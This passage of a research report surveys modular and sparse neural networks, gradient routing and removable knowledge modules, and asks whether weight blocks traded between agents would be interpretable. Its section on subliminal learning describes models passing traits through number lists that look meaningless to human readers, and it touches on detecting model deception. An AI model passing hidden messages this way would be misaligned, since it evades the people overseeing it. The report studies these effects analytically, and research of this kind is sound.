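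As λ increased, the networks split into modules by axis. One module connected the left–right coordinates to the left and right moves, and another did the same for up and down. The three-dimensional task produced a third module. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that specifies which key to fetch, because both need it.

The team then automated the search for modules. A standard program, the Louvain algorithm, moves neurons between groups as long as this raises Q. On layered networks it tended to split modules, so the new method then merges neighbouring groups if this raises the sum of two scores, isolation and alignment. Isolation is the share of a group's connection weight that stays inside the group. Alignment is the agreement between groups in the wiring and groups of neurons that are active together. Averaged over the values of λ, isolation rose from 0.72 with the standard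 program to 0.92, and alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this gain is automatic, because the method merges groups to raise these same scores.

The better evidence comes from interventions. The team disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, then watched 10,000 games.

| Network, from Soligo and colleagues | Axis of disabled module | Share of moves along that axis, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
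|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Forward–back | 36% → 6% | 77% → 40% |
| The same | Left–right | 43% → 6% | 77% → 45% |
| The same | Up–down | 21% → 6% | 77% → 53% |
| Keys, strong penalty | Up–down | 51% → 2% | 94% → 35% |
| The same | Left–right | 49% → 3% | 94% → 39% |
| Keys, weak penalty | Up–down | 50% → 5% | 99% → 40% |
| The same | Left–right | 50% → 28% | 99% → 16% |

With a strong enough penalty, the modules' functions match their wiring. The match is clearer than the one Hod and colleagues found in ordinary image classifiers, although here the inputs and outputs were already separated by axis.

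The paper also argues that the remaining modules keep making sound decisions, because the share of moves that end in failure doesn't rise in the obstacle tasks. I don't find this convincing. With the forward–back module disabled, the agent makes roughly ten times as many moves per game, so each move is less likely to be the one that ends it, even though the share of games it fails rises from 23% to 60%.

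When modules first appeared, average returns had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer. The 3% loss guessed for the invented trading agents with separate parts is within the range of these falls in returns. But the modular networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters, and a 12% loss might be worthwhile for an agent short of storage because it would leave room for many more skills.

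The penalty sometimes simplified the task as well. At higher values of λ, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until some used only the goal. Such a network is easier to understand partly because it does less. Similarly, the languages in Kirby's experiment first became easier to learn by losing distinctions.

The team also trained an agent to play the video game Pong. The agent could move along only one axis and developed only one module, but the team could see from its sparse wiring that it relied heavily on its opponent's position. This would mislead it against an opponent that played differently. After the team removed that input and retrained the agent, it played almost as well as before. Sparsity can therefore make a network easier to read even when the network doesn't divide into modules.

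### One weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained extremely sparse language models at OpenAI to predict Python code. They limited the number of nonzero weights (L0) directly rather than adding a penalty. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They let all the weights be nonzero at the start and gradually lowered the limit, until about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited the active neurons to about one in four.

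To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could keep the task loss at 0.15 when every neuron and internal channel outside it was fixed at its average activity. Measured in nats, the usual unit, that loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights between its parts.

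The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly hurt performance on the task, so the full model did depend on it. The circuit for quotation marks has 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head, which retrieves information from earlier text, then copies the kind to the end of the string.

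The circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. I think this successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit. But the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

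Small circuits are not necessarily separate, because small circuits for different tasks can share neurons. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. An agent that copied the circuit would have to cut or reconnect the other 32. The six main channels for the nested lists have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

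Cutting the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but models less capable. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and the model more capable. But this approach needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, and the team considers it infeasible for training the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

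To avoid some of this drawback, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators, called bridges, that convert between the two models' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's signals, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind. They call these results preliminary.

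Later work has been partly encouraging. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a use that can be described. They deleted one weight at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule to identify those places, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". To check the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of the performance lost through the deletion, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of the text, and the result had to hold on new text.

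| Model, from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model, same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The difference is large, but even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some of the weights without descriptions may have uses that a short test on neighbouring words can't express.

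Drori is more sceptical. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main OpenAI results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations. As with Csordás's masks, the search may find a circuit that the full network doesn't use. Testing whether the model needs the circuit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and the OpenAI team accepts that fixing neurons at their average activity is an imperfect check.

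Another option is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with a limit of 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each feedforward layer. A second language model wrote descriptions of 100 of the neurons and used them to guess which new passages would activate each one. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% by chance. The sparse model needed eight times as many feedforward neurons as the ordinary one, so this kind of sparsity takes more storage.

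It may also be possible to simplify a model after training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, AB, so that each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The paper reports smaller circuits than other methods gave, including in a 27-billion-parameter model, though it replaced only one matrix there. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the neurons of ordinary language models already describe their computations as sparsely as the features extracted by a common interpretability tool. If so, special training may be less necessary than it seems.

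### Complexity moves to whatever is free

Optimisation lowers a penalty in whatever way reduces performance least, which may not be the way the experimenter intended. Soligo's team saw a small example when they subtracted 1 instead of 0.95 from the length of each link. This left no penalty on links between neurons directly in line with each other, and the networks filled up with them. The modules looked very isolated, but their alignment with the neurons' activity never rose above 0.3.

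An activity penalty can fail in a similar way. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an earlier method lowered the neurons' average activity without a strict limit, which can hide a neuron's unrelated responses by making them smaller. Tools for studying networks can have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy case in which such a tool rewrites a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The result matches the network's behaviour but hides how the network produces it.

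### Charging for the exchange

These penalties all apply inside a network. Liu's, Soligo's and Gao's teams didn't have networks trade weights, so their results don't show whether an exchange would stay simple. The commenter was worried about the exchange in particular, and this report has only reasoning, not experiments, on that point.

The invented agents need some rule for packing a skill in the donor and installing it in the recipient. An experimenter could charge for several features of the exchange at once:

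total loss = task error + λ₁ × size of weights + λ₂ × bits sent + λ₃ × links between block and host + λ₄ × length of the exchange rule

Penalising message bits discourages waste, but it also rewards compression, as Hobson warned. Agents can shorten their messages by storing more shared information in advance. If every agent stores the same 1,024 small routines, a ten-bit number can refer to any of them, but anyone who intercepts the message needs the library to interpret it. The complexity has moved from the message into storage, so λ₂ works as intended only if λ₁ penalises storage enough too.

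Penalising links between a block and its host looks more promising, because a block with ten links has fewer signals to match in a new host than a block with a thousand. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* already applies a similar penalty within a single network, to the information that two groups of neurons share.

But the effect depends on how the experimenter measures a link. Suppose the charge is proportional to the size of the link's weight, and weights inside the block are free. A signal that crosses a link of weight 1 and then passes through an internal weight of 1 could instead use weights of 0.01 and 100. The block computes the same thing, and the charge falls by 99%. Counting the links prevents this but encourages packing. A maze block that needs to know whether there are walls to the left, to the right and ahead could receive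 all three answers in one number:

left + 2 × right + 4 × ahead

where each is 1 for a wall and 0 for none. The number runs from 0 to 7 and identifies every combination, so one link replaces three and becomes harder to read. Real networks do use the size of a signal to carry information, as the OpenAI model did for the depth of a list. Adding random noise to each link during training would make both tricks less attractive, because it drowns out very weak signals and blurs packed ones.

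The length of the exchange rule comes closest to what the commenter meant by "baroque". Scrambling the blocks takes extra instructions, so even a small λ₄ penalises it if it doesn't help the agents. A complication that improves performance slightly survives only if the improvement outweighs the penalty. This penalty should therefore remove pointless complications, which is much of what the commenter wanted.

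Regularisation won't necessarily leave a rule that people can read. For example, in a row of black and white cells, a rule can set each cell's next colour using only its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule, because three black or white cells have eight possible combinations. Yet some of these rules turn a single black cell into a pattern that looks random, and the only known way to find out what comes next is to run the rule. An exchange rule that grew a block of weights from a short seed could be just as short and hard to understand. Shuvaev's generator networks are a milder case, since no part of them corresponded to a particular skill.

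A longer description can also be easier to read. Recording where a million nonzero weights are takes about 8 million bits if there are 100 million possible positions, and about 11 million if there are a billion. In the OpenAI experiments, models with more positions and the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits. The extra positions let each part do fewer jobs. A penalty on total description length would favour the smaller, more tangled model unless the larger one predicted well enough to make up for the extra bits.

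The experimenter could avoid part of the problem by writing the exchange rule by hand and keeping it fixed, so that it can't become more complicated as the population evolves. The rule might be to copy the donor's seventh block into the recipient's seventh slot. Libraries of adapters already work roughly like this, and Sakana's merging program also uses a fixed procedure. The blocks could still become complicated, because a copying rule doesn't prevent a block from needing its inputs in an encoding that other blocks don't use, or from using its first few layers as a decoder. The experimenter would still need to penalise links and weights, and to keep the penalties low enough that the agents don't reduce both penalties by exchanging skills that hardly do anything.

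## Would parts that agents can swap be understandable to people?

A block of weights can fit easily into a new host, need only a few connections and be transferred by a simple rule, yet still work in a way that people can't understand. Agents only need to know what a block is for and how to connect it, but researchers also want to know how it works and when it will fail. The argument's last premise is that researchers will be able to understand these things about the blocks that suit agents.

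Programmers already use parts that they can swap without understanding how they work. They seldom write a whole program themselves, and instead call functions from libraries that other people wrote. A function's interface consists of its name, the inputs it accepts and the output it returns. A programmer who knows the interface can use the function without reading its code, or replace it with another version that has the same interface. Library functions are therefore modular, labelled and easy to exchange, but the programs that call them run equally well whether the functions' code is clear or incomprehensible.

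A famous example is a short function in the video game *Quake III Arena* that takes a number x and returns roughly 1/√x, which a game constantly needs to work out how light falls on surfaces. The function reads the bits that store x as a whole number, halves that number and subtracts the result from 1,597,463,007. Then it reads the bits of the answer as an ordinary number again and makes one small correction. For x = 4, this gives 0.483 before the correction and 0.499 after it, and the right answer is 0.5.

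Anyone could copy the function without knowing why it works. It works because a number's bits, read as a whole number, grow roughly in line with its logarithm, so halving and subtracting produce roughly the logarithm of 1/√x. People worked this out, but they only had to explain a few lines of code that a programmer had written with a method in mind, whereas a maze block would have 250,000 weights that no one wrote.

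Trade wouldn't remove everything that a person would object to. In a population of 1,000 agents, chance outweighs differences in success smaller than about one in a thousand. If a block behaves badly in one maze out of 100,000, and an agent meets 100 mazes in its life, only one carrier in a thousand will run into the problem. The block can therefore spread almost as freely as a sound one, even though that rare behaviour may be the main thing a researcher needs to know about.

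### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Researchers can test a simpler version of the premise by forcing a network to have separate parts and checking whether it becomes easier to interpret. In 2021, Filan and colleagues trained some of their small networks to be more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy, and hoped that engineers could divide them into meaningful clusters. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) examined what such clusters do in a wider range of networks.

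Before training, they divided the neurons on each side of a layer into k groups of equal size and paired each input group with an output group. The division was arbitrary, because choosing the groups more carefully brought no lasting benefit. They defined the layer's clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

If the weights inside clusters are 3 and 2 and the weights between clusters are 1 and 1, C is 13/15, or about 0.87. A layer with no preference for its clusters scores about 1/k. Training then minimised

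task error − λC

so the network gained by moving its weight inside the clusters.

They trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs, and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They also fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text, and a billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on a set of chemistry questions. Most experiments used four clusters.

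Fine-tuning with the loss raised Pythia-70m's clusterability with four clusters from 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance, to 0.97 after two passes through the data. The addition network solved its task completely with every component fully divided. In GPT-2 small, some layers could be clustered more than others before the model's predictions got worse.

Squaring the weights may make the division look cleaner than it is. With four clusters, three quarters of the possible links run between clusters. If all links inside clusters were equally strong and all links between them equally weak, a C of 0.97 would make an inside link about nine or ten times as strong as an outside one. But the outside links would be three times as numerous, so they would still make up roughly a quarter of the total absolute weight.

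The team tested what each cluster does by running the network with only that cluster switched on, to see whether it was sufficient for a task, and then with only that cluster switched off, to see whether it was necessary. In the photograph network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly handled ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the team wondered whether it had learned to detect pointed fronts. This apparent theme may be a coincidence, because when ten classes are divided among four clusters, a person can usually think of a theme for at least one of the groups.

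Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. They withdrew that paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well". The 2025 paper at first repeated the claim that clusters specialise. Its later version, renamed *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that clustered networks have smaller circuits than ordinary ones but don't show more task specialisation.

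The GPT-2 experiment may even have produced the opposite of specialisation. The team took predictions that the full model got right and tested each cluster alone. In one place, the paper describes the result as the number of clusters a prediction needs, with about 30% of the ordinary model's predictions relying on all four, compared with about 1% of the modular model's. An appendix instead defines the count as the number of clusters that fail alone. On that reading, one cluster in the modular model often failed on a prediction while the other three each succeeded alone. Those three clusters would be redundant, like the near-identical neurons that dropout produced in earlier experiments.

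The smaller circuits are a more solid gain. For each class of picture, a program removed every connection it could without hurting recognition of that class, and counted the parameters that remained. The ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, so clustering made circuits about 38% smaller. Part of this reduction is probably automatic, because the loss pushes most weights between clusters towards zero, and a pruning program can remove such weights with little effect on recognition. A comparison with a network that had as many near-zero weights in random places would help separate the effect of clustering from that of sparsity.

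The addition network's internal patterns closely resembled those of an ordinary network that researchers had already analyzed, so Golechha and colleagues inferred that both use the same algorithm, which represents numbers as positions on circles. Dividing the network left a person with fewer connections to search, but it didn't make the algorithm simpler, and someone who didn't already know it would still have had to discover it.

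They also give a theoretical reason to expect simpler networks. The number of nearly separate directions that fit into a layer can grow exponentially with its width, so splitting a wide layer into several narrow clusters leaves room for far fewer features. This limits what the network can represent and, as they acknowledge, what it can compute. It doesn't determine which features end up in which cluster, and features can still overlap inside one.

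### Messages that only a model can use

Models can also pass on information that a person wouldn't notice in the message. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Cloud and others described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on only the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now often named the teacher's. The student picked up the trait when the two had the same base model, but generally not when they had different ones.

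That condition is awkward for the trading argument. Common ancestry makes weights easier to exchange, but it apparently also lets one model pick up a trait from another's output, even when a person who read all of that output would see only meaningless lists of numbers.

Later work has partly explained the effect and made it look less general. One proposal is that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely in turn. Another group found that the effect depends on the few positions in the lists where the teacher's preference changed which number came next. When they left these positions out of the training, the effect disappeared. Someone with access to both versions of the teacher could therefore have found the digits that carried the message by comparing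 the two versions' predictions.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. LoRA is the low-rank kind of adapter, and a higher rank gives it more weights to train. The team trained students on 10,000 lists each, using different ranks. Students learned to prefer cats most strongly at rank 8, and eagles, owls and wolves at or near rank 64. The effect was weaker at higher and lower ranks, and no rank produced a preference for dolphins. When the team fine-tuned all the model's weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

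The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. By default, the Qwen model they used is told it is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The team either replaced this prompt with one that called the model ChatGPT or removed it. The table shows the share of students' answers that mentioned a wolf after training at rank 8 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

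| Training prompt, from Nief and colleagues | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The highest figure in each column is where the test prompt matches the training prompt. A student that talked about wolves almost every time under one prompt almost never did so under another. Someone who tested it only under the second prompt would have concluded that training had not changed it.

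The team then traced part of the mechanism by switching the adapter on for some words and off for others while the model was running. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it off only at that word removed nearly all of it. The signal came mainly from early feedforward layers. Researchers with access to the weights could therefore find where the trait enters the computation, but Nief and colleagues say they still don't know exactly why training on mismatched digits stores a preference for an animal there.

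Their title claims somewhat more than they could test. Cloud's team got its most reliable results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. The effect may depend on adapters there too, but nobody outside the company can check. Among open models, Nief's team found the effect in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1.

Subliminal learning is too fragile to support a general claim that related models constantly exchange hidden messages. It also involves training on another model's output, whereas the imagined agents copy weights directly. But adapters are the closest thing engineers have to tradable blocks. If an adapter trained only on numbers can contain a preference for wolves, a block that agents correctly label a maze-solver can also contain things unrelated to mazes.

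### Choosing the job in advance

A developer who wants a part with a known job can assign the job before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which weights learn from which examples. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask:

change in weight = −η × mask × slope of the loss

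The mask depends on both the example and the weight. Where it is 1, the weight learns from the example normally, and where it is 0, the example has no effect on the weight. In practice, the mask usually acts on the slopes as they pass back through chosen neurons, which also affects the weights further back. The mask restricts only learning, so the network still uses all its parts to produce an answer.

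In a simple test, researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from it. They used digits 0 to 4 to train only the first half of the code and digits 5 to 9 to train only the second half, with a penalty that kept the code sparse. They then trained a separate network to rebuild pictures from the second half alone. It rebuilt digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blur for every picture of the other digits. This split doesn't happen by default, since a code trained on only one set of digits can normally represent the other set quite well.

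The next test used a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", the team let the model learn only through one of its internal channels in the middle layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that channel were spellings and fragments of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and other related places, even though the team had restricted learning this way only for "California". They could also make the model write about California by adding a number to that channel.

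Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Once a part contains something useful for a topic, it also helps the network predict unlabelled examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. This helps with a weakness of the method, which is that a developer can never label everything. If a filter removes only the labelled examples, the whole network can still learn from the unlabelled ones.

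They also used the method to remove abilities from small models trained on children's stories. They added neurons, routed stories about trees and forests to them, and then deleted them. Restoring the lost ability through further training was nearly as hard as teaching it to a model that had never learned it. They report that the approach also worked in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. In a game, they trained one part of an agent to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts, then deleted the ghost part to make the agent favour diamonds. This is close to the module pruning that Ngo proposed, except that nobody had to search for the module.

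### Knowledge with an off switch

Working with Anthropic, the software company AE Studio has run the largest tests so far. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) wanted to give a vetted virology laboratory a model with advanced virology knowledge and everyone else the same model without it. Training a separate model for every combination of permissions would cost too much.

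Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, gives the model a module for each sensitive subject, made of a few extra neurons in every feedforward layer. During training on text about viruses, the model uses the general weights and the virology module together, but the program updates the general weights less often than the module, and sometimes not at all. On general text, the program occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it. Deleting a module's neurons removes the knowledge stored in them.

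The team measured performance as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means the loss matched the ordinary model's at the end of training, and 0.5 means it matched halfway through.

| Model size, from Roland and colleagues | Removable subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million parameters | Four of 48 topics in children's stories | One model matched five that the team had trained on different selections of topics |
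| 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code | Deleting modules worked nearly as well as never training on the subjects |
| Seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion | Sensitive subjects at 1% of the general data | The gap between kept and removed abilities grew with size |

The second experiment is the most realistic. The sensitive subjects made up about 40 million word fragments each, compared with 16 billion of general text. The team also tried to restore the deleted knowledge, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning on dangerous material. The GRAM model resisted this about as well as a model that had never seen the material. A model treated with a method that tries to erase knowledge after ordinary training recovered nearly all of its ability.

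The scores in the last row of the table are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A model with no virology module can work out some virology from general biology and chemistry, and a larger model can probably work out more.

Adapters did as well as GRAM in the main tests when the team trained them on top of a model that had seen none of the sensitive material, but they did less well in two situations. First, performance fell in every subject when several adapters were active together. GRAM's modules worked as well together as alone, even though training had mostly used them one at a time, so four modules give 16 usable combinations from one training run. Second, when the team removed half of the labels, deleting GRAM modules removed more knowledge than either adapters or filtering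 did, presumably because of absorption.

The first of these results matters for trading because an agent has to run several skills at once. However, all the modules were trained in the same network. Roland and colleagues didn't move one into a separately trained network, so their experiments show that a module can be easy to remove, but not that it is easy to transfer. They describe the work as preliminary, had not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and say that Anthropic hasn't applied the method to its production models.

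This route skips most of the difficult steps in the commenter's proposal. A person writes the label first and training fills the module to match it, so nobody has to make storage scarce, keep agents trading or wait for a common set of labels to evolve. Selection might find useful divisions that no developer had thought of, but a person would have to work out those modules' labels afterwards.

### What a label leaves out

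A label such as "virology" describes the data a module was trained on. The module contains whatever helped the model predict that data and wasn't already in the general weights. That includes facts about viruses, but it might also include the abbreviations, citation habits and stock phrases of virology papers. If a developer deletes the module and the model gets worse at predicting such papers, the developer can't tell from the score how much of the loss is knowledge of viruses and how much is familiarity with the way the papers are written.

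The label also doesn't explain how the module reaches an answer. The virology neurons are in every layer and work together with the general weights, so a full explanation would have to include both. Inside the module, features can overlap as they do in an ordinary network. To follow a computation step by step, a researcher would still need other methods, such as the weight-sparse training that produced a nine-edge circuit for quotation marks.

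Knowing a module's label is still enough for some purposes. A company that wants to withhold virology knowledge needs to check that deleting the module removes the ability and that attackers can't easily restore it. It can measure both without understanding how the module works. Finding out whether a model is trying to deceive the company is harder, because the company has no large collection of texts it can confidently label as deception by that model. It might find proxies, and absorption might make up for the missing labels, but so far the evidence for absorption comes mostly from topics such as places, forests and viruses.

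### Testing one block at a time

A defender of the commenter's argument could say that separate parts narrow the search for the cause of a behaviour, even if nobody understands how the parts work. Suppose an agent has 20 blocks and one of them is causing some bad behaviour. A researcher can switch off half of the blocks, see whether the behaviour stops, and keep halving the set of candidates until she finds the block, which takes at most five tests. In a tangled network, switching off half of the weights would probably break everything, and she would learn very little.

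Trade would have an advantage over a single modular network, because researchers could study one part and learn about many agents. If a maze block spread to 400 agents, one careful study of it would explain part of each one. The block would also appear with different partners in different agents, so researchers could compare agents that carry it with agents that don't, much as geneticists look for the effects of a gene variant in a large group of people. The invented agents each hold four of 20 skills, which allows 4,845 combinations. If each skill existed in only one version, a program could test every possible agent.

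In practice, each skill would exist in many slightly different versions, because copying introduces random changes. If several blocks can do the same job, as some of GPT-2's clusters apparently could, switching them off one at a time will make each look unimportant, so a researcher also has to test blocks alone and in groups. A behaviour can also depend on the circumstances of the test, like the preference for wolves that appeared under one system prompt but not another. The researcher would need about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million.

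The size of the interface may therefore matter more than how clearly a block is labeled. If a maze block receives ten yes-or-no signals and keeps no memory between uses, it has 1,024 possible inputs, and a program can try them all. With 30 signals there are about a billion inputs, which a program can still test if the block is small. The researcher would then know what the block does for every input, including rare ones, however strange its weights look. With 100 signals, or one link that carries a finely graded number, she could test only a sample of the inputs. A block with memory is harder still to test, because its response can depend on everything it has received before.
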